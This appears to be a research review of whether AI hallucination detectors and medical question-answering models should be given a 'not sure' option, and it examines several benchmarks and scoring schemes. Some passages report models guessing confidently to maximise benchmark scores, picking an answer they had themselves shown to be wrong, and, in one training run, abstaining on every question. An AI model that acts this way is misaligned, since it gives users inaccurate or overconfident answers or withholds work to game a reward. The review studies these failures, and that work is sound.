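Some of the figures with the passage also cannot be right as printed. With the "not sure" option, Qwen2.5-3B has a precision of 0.470 and an F1 of 0.692, but at that precision even perfect recall would give an F1 of only 0.64. Three other results have the same problem, including UltraMedical's with the option. F1 may have been calculated differently here, or the figures may combine separate runs. Either way, small differences between these models mean little.

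In a hospital, coverage could also rise for the wrong reason. If detectors behave like the answerers that Joren and colleagues tested, they would abstain less when given even an unhelpful guideline.

### Medical models and the option

Pandit and colleagues observe that the medical models judged nearly every item. Without the passage, OpenBioLLM-8B gave a verdict on 99.7% of items and BioMistral-7B on 99.2%. Their accuracy did little to justify this, since about half of their flags were correct, roughly what random flagging would achieve.

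It is less clear that medical training is the cause. Three general models (GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B) also gave verdicts on more than 98% of items. UltraMedical declined 30.3% of items, compared with 1.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was built from. With only three medical models, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

UltraMedical also shows that frequent abstention is not necessarily a sign of good judgement. When it could answer "not sure", its precision without the passage fell from 0.564 to 0.491. It abstained on nearly a third of the items, and its flags on the rest were still no better than chance.

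### Newer models and invented subjects

The HaluCheck benchmark tests the "not sure" option on much newer models, though on general knowledge instead of medicine. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe building its nearly 43,000 examples in English and Chinese. For one part, they had language models alter names, numbers or details in Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. Some changes are obvious, such as turning an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 into a Norwegian one formed in 1985. Others are tiny, such as changing a song's 29-week run to 28 weeks. For another part, the models wrote encyclopedia entries about things that do not exist, such as lunar ceremonies in the "Kingdom of Virell".

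Fourteen detectors labelled each text as containing a hallucination, not containing one, or "Uncertain", without seeing a source passage. The table gives the English results for eight of them. HaluCheck's accuracy score counts "Uncertain" as half right, so the third column removes that credit to show how often a definite verdict was correct. The last two columns cover the invented subjects, where every text is false.

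| Detector | Accuracy, real subjects | "Uncertain", real subjects | Definite verdicts correct | "Uncertain", invented subjects | Flagged, invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 81.8% | 12.2% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75.3% | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84.4% | 6.6% | 93.4% |
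| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74.2% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.0% | 4.9% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.6% | 43.8% | 63.4% | 91.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 2.2% | 94.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro used the "not sure" option roughly as supporters of the option would hope. It declined to judge about one in six texts on real subjects, and nearly 92% of its definite verdicts were correct. GPT-5 Mini reached 84%, but only by declining to judge more than half the texts.

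On invented subjects, Qiu and colleagues find that stronger models tend to choose "Uncertain", and they take this as evidence that such models better "know what they do not know". The Gemini and GPT pairs fit this pattern: Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose "Uncertain" for more than 90% of the invented entries, while the smaller model in each pair flagged most of them. But the DeepSeek pair shows the opposite pattern, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the weaker models on real subjects, chose "Uncertain" for 91.4%. The tendency holds for some of the best models but is too inconsistent to serve as a measure of ability.

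It's also debatable which reply is better. A detector with no information about the Kingdom of Virell can't conclude that the place is fictional, because plenty of real places and people are obscure, so "uncertain" is the honest answer. But someone would then have to check more than nine in ten of these texts by hand. The models that flagged the invented entries were right every time, but they may simply flag most text that looks unfamiliar. Qwen3-8B flagged 94.8% of the invented entries, yet did little better than chance on real subjects. None of the 14 models passed many of the English entries as true. The worst, Qwen3-32B, passed about 7%.

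The prompt may have encouraged uncertainty about invented subjects. Of its three worked examples, the one with the answer "uncertain" is about an obscure regional novelist who wins a literary prize, which closely resembles an entry on an invented subject. A model that learns well from examples would tend to answer "uncertain" for similar texts, even if it could not detect the limits of its knowledge.

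Altered Wikipedia passages are somewhat artificial, so Qiu and colleagues also tested the 14 models on 400 texts from collections of hallucinations that models had produced naturally. The models that abstained most on one set also abstained most on the other, with a correlation of 0.95 in Chinese and 0.97 in English. Each model's tendency to abstain seems fairly stable, at least on general text with this kind of prompt.

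HaluCheck supports two of MedHallu's findings about evidence. When Qiu and colleagues gave five Qwen3 models web search results, accuracy improved and the models chose "Uncertain" less often, much as the source passage raised coverage in MedHallu. Letting the same models reason before answering also made them less uncertain about invented subjects. The second finding is more worrying, because having the evidence in the prompt seems to have stopped models from abstaining even though they could not use it well. This result comes from a part of the benchmark that uses logs of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as search engines. To find an error in a log, a detector has to compare the log's steps with each other and with the user's request, all of which are in the prompt. On the Chinese logs, 13 of the 14 models were right between 45% and 55% of the time,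 about as often as guessing, and none of these 13 chose "Uncertain" more than 0.3% of the time.

All 14 models had the "Uncertain" option throughout the main test, so HaluCheck can't show whether they would have done worse without it. MedHallu used older models but remains the more direct test of whether the option helps.

### The wording of the option

The effect of adding an extra reply option depends heavily on how the prompt describes it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied models that judge claims against sometimes conflicting evidence. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, and the models could reply "supports", "refutes", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting".

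In an earlier version with no "conflicting" label, the judge declared more than 84% of the conflicting claims either supported or refuted. Once the label was available, a panel of three models did this for 18.7% of them. This is good evidence for letting detectors say "not sure", and it also suggests that a single "not sure" option may be too crude. The judge without the "conflicting" label could already say that it lacked evidence, but these claims had plenty of evidence on both sides. Searching for another document may help when evidence is missing, but Xu points out that it won't help when the detector already has two studies that disagree, which is common in medicine.

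Besides listing the new label, however, the panel's prompt described four situations that call for "conflicting", instructed the models not to reduce such cases to a simple verdict, and gave three worked examples. Four newer models with the same prompt still chose a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the conflicting claims. When Xu replaced this prompt with a neutral one that only named the four labels, the figure rose to between 59.3% and 64.4%. These rates rely on the dataset's own labels, which Xu could not verify independently, but the comparison between prompts uses the same claims and labels. Most of MedHallu's critics and defenders would probably agree that anyone adding the option needs to test its wording on cases where the right reply is known.

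Even detailed wording leaves some doubt unreported. Xu's study includes the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel had both pieces of evidence and could answer "conflicting", but it answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

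## The view that models do not recognise when they should abstain

Xu's panel could have answered "conflicting" on face masks but chose "refutes" with high confidence. Sceptics of the "not sure" option expect this to be common. They argue that an extra reply helps only if the model can identify which items call for it. A model that doesn't detect a gap in its own knowledge, or in the question, will answer as usual. The option could also do harm if users assume that a model that can abstain has good grounds for every answer it gives.

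All the evidence for this view comes from tests of models answering questions. Researchers take multiple-choice questions, usually from medical exams, and change them so that no listed answer is right, or so that an expert would want more information before choosing. They then count how often the model declines to answer. A detector instead judges whether a given answer is hallucinated, so these results bear only indirectly on the "not sure" option in MedHallu.

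### Exam questions with no right answer

Med-HALT (2023), the benchmark on which Kim and colleagues compared general and medical models, included two early tests of this kind. One replaced the right answer to a medical exam question with "None of the above" and checked whether the model chose it. The other, the false-confidence test, suggested a randomly chosen answer and asked the model whether it was correct. The second test is similar to detecting hallucinated answers, though it measures whether a model will go along with a suggestion.

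Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, built a fuller test called MetaMedQA. It measures how often a model recognises that the right option is missing, or that the question lacks the information needed to answer it. All twelve models they tested had serious trouble with this and kept giving confident answers when the right option was absent.

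Newer models do better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano on the 1,373 MetaMedQA items. GPT-5.5 recognised 67.8% of the questions with a missing answer and 56.2% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 19.1% and 25.9% for GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5.5 was better at spotting missing answers than unanswerable questions, while GPT-4.1 nano showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that these are separate skills, although two models aren't enough to establish it. GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise more than two in five of the unanswerable questions, and its mean confidence remained high when it was wrong.

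The wording of the abstention option also matters. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the right answer from questions in three medical collections and replaced it with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". Every other option was wrong, so the model should always have chosen the new reply. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, with three wrong answers listed, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time. It chose "I don't know" 25% of the time, the rate expected from picking at random among the four options, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Most of the 17 models chose the three replies in the same order of frequency.

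"None of the above" is a claim about the options that can be right or wrong, whereas "I don't know" is an abstention, and models chose it less often. When Guo and colleagues offered both and told models to choose "I don't know" if they were uncertain, the average model did so on 5% to 9% of questions, depending on the collection, and chose a wrong answer on 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

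Guo and colleagues also conclude that merely including an "I don't know" option makes models choose more wrong answers, but this is true of only some models. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.2's wrong answers fell by 2 points on the US licensing questions and rose by 3 on the journal cases. With written reasoning, they rose by 7 points on the licensing questions and fell by 6 on the journal cases. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions from each set, so the smaller shifts could easily be due to chance.

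Their claim that the problem worsens as models grow also needs care. They define a "humility deficit" as a model's accuracy when the right answer is present minus its abstention rate when that answer is absent. The deficit grows whenever accuracy improves and abstention stays the same, so a larger deficit does not mean a model has become worse at abstaining. On the journal cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" more often than the older GPT-4o, which did so only 30% of the time.

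### Questions with a key fact removed

Doctors more often face a missing fact than a missing option, because patients rarely mention everything relevant at once. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built the MedAbstain benchmark around this problem in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They took about 1,000 questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. GPT-4.1 mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one most needed to answer correctly, and rewrote the question without it.

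Each question then had four versions, with the fact kept or removed and with or without an extra option to abstain. The table shows results for eight models that answered MedQA questions directly, with no worked examples. "Wrong" means any answer other than the original question's correct answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

| Model | Abstains, complete question | Abstains, fact removed | Wrong, fact removed, no option | Wrong, fact removed, with option |
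|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 38% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 3% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 4% | 44% | 43% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 1% | 1% | 55% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 13% | 53% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13% | 21% | 52% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 26% |

Machcha and colleagues report that adding the option to abstain raised abstention more than removing facts did. That is bound to be true, since a model without the option cannot abstain. Comparing the first two columns is more useful, because the option is always available and only the question changes. Removing the most important fact raised abstention by at most 11 points in these eight models, and by one point or less in half of them.

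Qwen2.5-7B provides the strongest evidence for the option. With it, the model's wrong answers on the altered questions fell by more than half, although its right answers also fell, from 43% to 25%. It also abstained on 38% of the complete questions, so much of the change came from a general tendency to abstain. The four GPT models in the study never abstained, and their wrong answers on the altered questions rose by 4 to 8 points when the option was present. Zero abstentions in every version of both question sets is odd and may point to a fault in how the researchers recorded the replies, since GPT-4o readily answered "not sure" as a detector in MedHallu.

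A model that answers an altered question can still be right. When the key fact was removed and there was no option to abstain, GPT-4.1 still picked the original answer 69% of the time. The remaining details may have pointed to that answer, or the question may have been in the model's training data. Whether the model should have abstained depends on whether a clinician would act on such an answer.

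### What the human check found

Machcha and colleagues had annotators examine 50 of the questions and judge whether a human expert given the altered version would defer, ask for more information or order further tests. The annotators said yes in 38 of the 49 cases they labelled (77.55%). The researchers then compared these judgements with the behaviour of Qwen models, which abstained in seven cases. Five of those were among the 38 that called for abstention, so precision was 71.43% (5 of 7) and recall was 13.16% (5 of 38).

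A model with this recall would abstain in about 13 of every 100 cases that call for abstention and answer the other 87. The precision means two needless abstentions for every five justified ones, so the model would also abstain on about five questions that an expert would have been willing to answer.

The 71% precision that Machcha and colleagues take as a sign that models rarely abstain without need is slightly lower than a model would get by abstaining at random. Because 77.55% of the labelled cases called for abstention, random abstention would have a precision of about 78%. The models abstained in 13% of the cases that called for it and in 18% (2 of 11) of those that didn't. Seven abstentions are too few to show that the models were worse than chance, but they provide no evidence against the sceptics' central claim that models cannot tell the two kinds of question apart.

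The recall is also uncertain because the sample has 38 cases. The true figure could plausibly lie between about 6% and 27%, and even at the top of that range the models would fail to recognise most of the cases. The figure applies only to Qwen models.

The prompt may account for some of the failure. The researchers told models that "Only one of these options is correct" and asked them to make their best effort to select it. They kept this wording when they added the option to abstain and removed the key fact. A model that follows instructions well therefore has some reason to answer anyway, so the test measures what models do when they can abstain but the prompt gives them no reason to.

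### Whether larger prediction sets mean more doubt

Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives each question a set of answers large enough to include the right one about nine times in ten. A larger set is meant to indicate that the model is less certain. They report that adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets far more than removing facts did, and infer that the option makes models more aware of their uncertainty.

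A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the abstention option gives the set one more answer to include. When GPT-4.1 nano reasoned step by step on MedQA, its average set grew from exactly 5 answers to exactly 6. On AMBOSS, where the number of options varies, it grew from 5.71 to 6.71. The set already held every available answer, so it had to grow by one, and the increase does not show whether the model was in doubt.

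If much of the growth comes from the extra answer, the option should affect weak models most, because their sets already contain nearly every answer. The table shows average set sizes on MedQA for direct answers without examples, using LAC, the simpler of the study's two methods for building the sets.

| Model | Complete question | Option added | Fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 |
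| Phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 |
| GPT-4o | 2.54 | 2.95 | 3.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.38 | 5.32 | 4.46 |

The smallest Qwen model's sets held most of the five options before the abstention option was added, and grew by almost one answer afterwards. In the four models with the smallest sets, removing a fact had a larger effect than adding the option, contrary to the overall finding. APS, the study's other method, favours the option more, but GPT-4.1's sets under APS already held 4.5 of the five options and grew to 5.6 of six.

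The extra option does not explain all of the growth in set sizes. A model that gave abstaining a low probability could leave that option out of its set, and Qwen2.5-7B's sets grew by more than one option, so some of the growth in such models probably reflects doubt. However, set sizes are only comparable when the number of options stays the same, and on that comparison the stronger models became less certain when a fact was removed. GPT-4.1's sets grew by about a third, yet it never abstained. This suggests that a missing fact can change a model's probabilities without leading it to abstain.

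### Size, examples and reasoning

Machcha and colleagues found that larger models and more careful prompting did little to reduce these failures. In the Qwen2.5 family, abstention on the altered MedQA questions rose from 9% for the smallest model to 49% for the 7-billion-parameter model, then fell to 21% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

Worked examples made little difference on average, but they changed some models' abstention rates substantially, in opposite directions. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on the altered MedQA questions rose from 13% to 29%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 49% to 22%. Abstaining was the right answer in about a quarter of the examples available for these prompts. Both models ended up near that share, so they may have copied how often the examples abstained without getting better at judging when to abstain.

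Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models abstain. Asking models to reason step by step had little effect in MedAbstain, but Guo and colleagues found that it made models choose "None of the above" more often, by 2.4 to 8.5 points on average. Training a model to reason at length may make it less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which covers questions from many fields, found that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions.

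Machcha and colleagues report a similar pattern in Qwen models, which abstained slightly less often with their "thinking" mode on. That result is doubtful because the figures may not have come from thinking mode. For all ten models that allow a comparison, the accuracy printed for thinking mode on complete AMBOSS questions equals the average of the ordinary scores with and without examples.

### Questions the model has already solved

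In all these tests, a model might choose a wrong answer simply because it doesn't know the right one. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, dealt with this by testing each model on questions it had already answered correctly. They started with ten-option mathematics questions and excluded those where a second option might also be correct, such as a ratio written in a different form, which left 1,118 questions. Each model answered every question three times, and they kept the ones it got right every time. They then removed the right option and let the model choose one of the other nine or reply "ABSTAIN", under a scoring rule that penalised wrong answers.

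GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. These models had reliably found the right answer when it was on the list, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The rates may be higher outside mathematics. On a smaller set of questions from several fields, GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option 42.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% in mathematics, although the two sets differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

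Two of GPT-5 mini's written solutions show how this can happen. One correctly calculated that a series adds up to about 1.582, stated that this was not among the options, and chose 1.618 as the closest. The other reached the right answer, 3, and stated that it was not among the options. It then concluded that the question must have been about a related problem whose answer is 6, and chose that.

The claim that models fail to recognise when they should abstain doesn't fit either case, because the model recognised that the right answer was missing but didn't act on it. A student who calculated 1.582 in an exam might well choose 1.618 too, assuming the examiner had made a mistake. Models have seen many exam questions, nearly all with a right answer on the list, and may have learned to make the same assumption.

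### The reply: tell the model plainly

If models assume that a right answer must be on the list, telling them otherwise should help them abstain. Kim and Jung tested this on six models with three instructions. The first gave only the scoring rule and said that abstaining was allowed. The second told the model to abstain if unsure, and the third to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table shows how often each model picked a wrong option on mathematics questions it had reliably solved.

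| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if none is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

The third instruction cut every model's errors by between about a third and 70%. This is good evidence against the view that models cannot abstain when they should. It is also consistent with Xu's finding that judges of conflicting evidence did much better when the prompt described the cases that called for the extra label.

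Telling models to abstain if unsure, the instruction closest to an ordinary "not sure" option, helped three of the six models and made the other three worse. This makes sense if a model has solved the problem, because its confidence in the series' sum, 1.582, is high and the instruction doesn't seem to apply. A prompt that names the specific fault to look for may therefore work better than a general invitation to express doubt.

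Sceptics can answer that the instruction did not eliminate the errors. The rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were measured with the plain instruction already in the prompt, and nobody running a hospital system can list in advance every way a question might be faulty. The test also cannot show whether the instruction improves judgement or just makes models abstain more often, even when the right option is available. Kim and Jung offered "ABSTAIN" only after removing the right option, so a model that abstained every time would have had a perfect score. They would also have to test the instruction with the right option still on the list.

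### Whether detectors have the same weakness

A detector avoids some of these difficulties because it judges one answer at a time, rather than picking the closest from a list of options. If GPT-5 mini had calculated 1.582 and then had to judge someone else's answer of 1.618, it could have flagged that answer. Abstention matters more when the detector lacks the facts to decide, so the questions with a missing fact are probably a better guide to detectors than those with a missing option.

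The detectors in MedHallu and HaluCheck abstained often in some conditions and almost never in others, so these results don't settle whether models recognise when they should abstain. Unlike MedAbstain, neither benchmark had experts mark which items called for abstention, so the recall of the detectors' abstentions is unknown.

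## The view that scoring and training must reward abstention

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that models guess, like students in an exam that gives nothing for a blank, because developers judge them by similar scores. GPT-5 mini, for example, worked out that the answer to a question was 1.582 and still chose 1.618. They first made the argument in a September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. On this view, a "not sure" option does little by itself, because the model has already learned that guessing scores better than abstaining, and the remedy is to change how tests, and then training, score an abstention.

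### Why guessing wins

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Always answering therefore maximises a model's expected score, even when it is only 5% sure of a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply such as "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

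Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most questions. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56. GPT-5-mini trailed on accuracy only because it guessed less. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

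This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but the further claim that such scores make models guess is less certain. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their headline scores, but they do not test this by training models under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini also fits this reasoning poorly, since OpenAI released it even though it often abstains and is less accurate as a result.

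The scoring argument also applies to models that can consult source text. Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that a model whose search finds nothing useful still gains by guessing if the test doesn't penalise errors.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Scoring is meant to explain why hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues trace their origin to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They prove a result that links giving answers to judging them. Take a collection of statements, half valid and half random errors, and sort them by whether the model gives each one a probability above a certain level. Then:

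error rate in answering ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses and E the number of wrong ones, so V/E is small when wrong responses far outnumber valid ones. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, which pretraining tends to keep small. When both terms are small, a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

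The result applies to models fresh from pretraining, and later training can change them. For example, the preprint notes that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a fixed list and said "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem also does not predict how well a detector like those in MedHallu will do, because judgments in the theorem are based on the model's raw probabilities rather than its reply to a prompt.

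### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and an abstention scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)c. This is above zero only when

p > c/(1 + c)

The table works this out for three penalties, with the expected score for a model that has an 80% chance of being right.

| Penalty for an error (c) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for answering at 80% |
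|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

(The preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. The *Nature* version has 3, which is what the formula gives.)

The principle comes from C. K. Chow, who showed in 1970 that a recognition system should reject a case when its chance of being right falls below a threshold set by the costs of errors and rejections. In a hospital, the penalty c for a wrong answer would be the number of right answers needed to make up for it. A detector could follow the same principle, though it would need separate penalties for missed hallucinations and false alarms.

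The rule works only if the model's estimate of p is accurate. If the estimate is 90% but the model is right 60% of the time, it will answer under a penalty of 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it. Their main version gives partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They want developers to add such rules to the popular tests, because separate hallucination tests have had little influence on which models look best.

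### Negative marking in medical exams

Medical schools have tried much the same thing with students. Some regularly give students in every year a progress test on what a new graduate should know. Beginners cannot answer most of the questions, so many of these tests have offered a "don't know" option worth no marks and deducted marks for errors. Kalai and colleagues list other exams that penalise wrong answers or used to, including India's entrance exam for medical schools (NEET) and earlier versions of the American SAT.

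Deducting marks for wrong answers does not always discourage guessing. On a question with four options, taking off a third of a mark sets the threshold for answering at 25%, which is the chance of a blind guess being right. A student who can rule out even one option therefore gains marks on average by guessing. NEET gives four marks for a right answer and takes off one for a wrong one, which sets the threshold at 20%, so even a blind guess gains marks on average.

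The usual complaint about this kind of marking is that it measures willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. Suppose two students have each narrowed ten questions down to two options. If each wrong answer loses a third of a mark, a student who guesses every time gains 3.3 marks on average, while a more cautious student who knows just as much but leaves the questions blank gains none. Dropping the deduction treats the two more equally, but it rewards blind guessing again.

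Tests of language models could have a similar problem. In HaluCheck, each model's tendency to abstain was about the same across different sets of texts, so a penalty for errors may partly reward general caution.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on four leading models, again with SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. In the table, the score is the share of right answers minus the penalty times the share of wrong ones.

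| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Same, with safeguard | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score, even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty (GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.28). This suggests that penalising errors matters more to the developer's choice than announcing the penalty.

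Without the safeguard, all four models scored higher when they were told the scoring rule, and in all cases but one they abstained more as the threshold rose. But even when told the rule, every model without the safeguard scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better to abstain on every question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less adjustment. In their test, RiskEval, they told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which went as high as 100, and let them reply "ABSTAIN" for no points. The questions came from a graduate-level science test, a set of school mathematics problems and Humanity's Last Exam. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, and their abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose. Instructing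 them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer as an abstention if the model's stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 and above. With scores divided by 1 + c, GPT-5 mini rose from −0.537 to −0.087 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" their uncertainty but fail to act on it.

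Besides ignoring the doubt they did express, the models were far too confident on these very hard questions. Even with the outside rule, all ten scored less than the zero they would have got by abstaining every time. Gemini 3 Flash's average stated confidence was 89%, and its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

The prompts may explain some of the difference between the two studies. RiskEval asked for "your best answer" and left the model to work out the threshold from the penalty, whereas Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold as a percentage. The models and questions also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

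*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two effects in small open models. The experiment tested 12 versions of four models, taken from successive stages of their training, on short factual questions. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the rule from Kalai and colleagues set at 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. In the worst case, 40% of a model's decisions fitted no consistent rule, because the model declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one.

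Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They still barely responded to the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the rule and 1 means following it exactly. Poor self-knowledge cannot explain this failure, since the prompt supplied the probability. These are small models, and the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. The result is still a reason not to treat a high abstention rate as a sign that a model is weighing risks. It also fits Kim and Jung's finding that a plain instruction about when to abstain works better than a scoring rule alone.

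### Training with a reward for abstaining

If models ignore a penalty in the prompt, the next step is to build it into training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues did this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) with two small open models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection of four-option medical entrance exam questions, to which they added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option.

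A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The reward for "I don't know", r, varied from −0.5 to 0.3. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − (1 − p), so answering beats abstaining when p > (1 + r)/2. The table adds this threshold to the published results. The untrained models also had the "I don't know" option.

| Model | Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
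|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | Untrained | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 65% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | Untrained | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
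| Qwen-3-4B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Both models abstained more as the reward rose, which supports the claim that incentives affect abstention. At a reward of −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of a blind guess being right, so abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, and neither model abstained.

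The best result for this view came from training Qwen with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining. Its wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, and 82% of the answers it gave were right, up from 71%. It also gave far fewer right answers, so whether the training is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1 point, the trained and untrained versions both score about 38 per 100 questions. If it is 3 points, the trained version scores 17 and the untrained one −17. With a reward of 0, training made Qwen worse whatever the penalty, since it was wrong about as often as before and right ten percentage points less often.

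Granite stopped answering altogether when the reward for abstaining was 0.3. Always abstaining was a good policy under that reward because it earned 0.30 per question. The Granite version trained with a reward of 0, which still answered about a fifth of the questions, would have earned only about 0.32 under the same scoring. Developers would have to set the reward separately for each model, since one that made the stronger model cautious gave the weaker one almost no incentive to answer.

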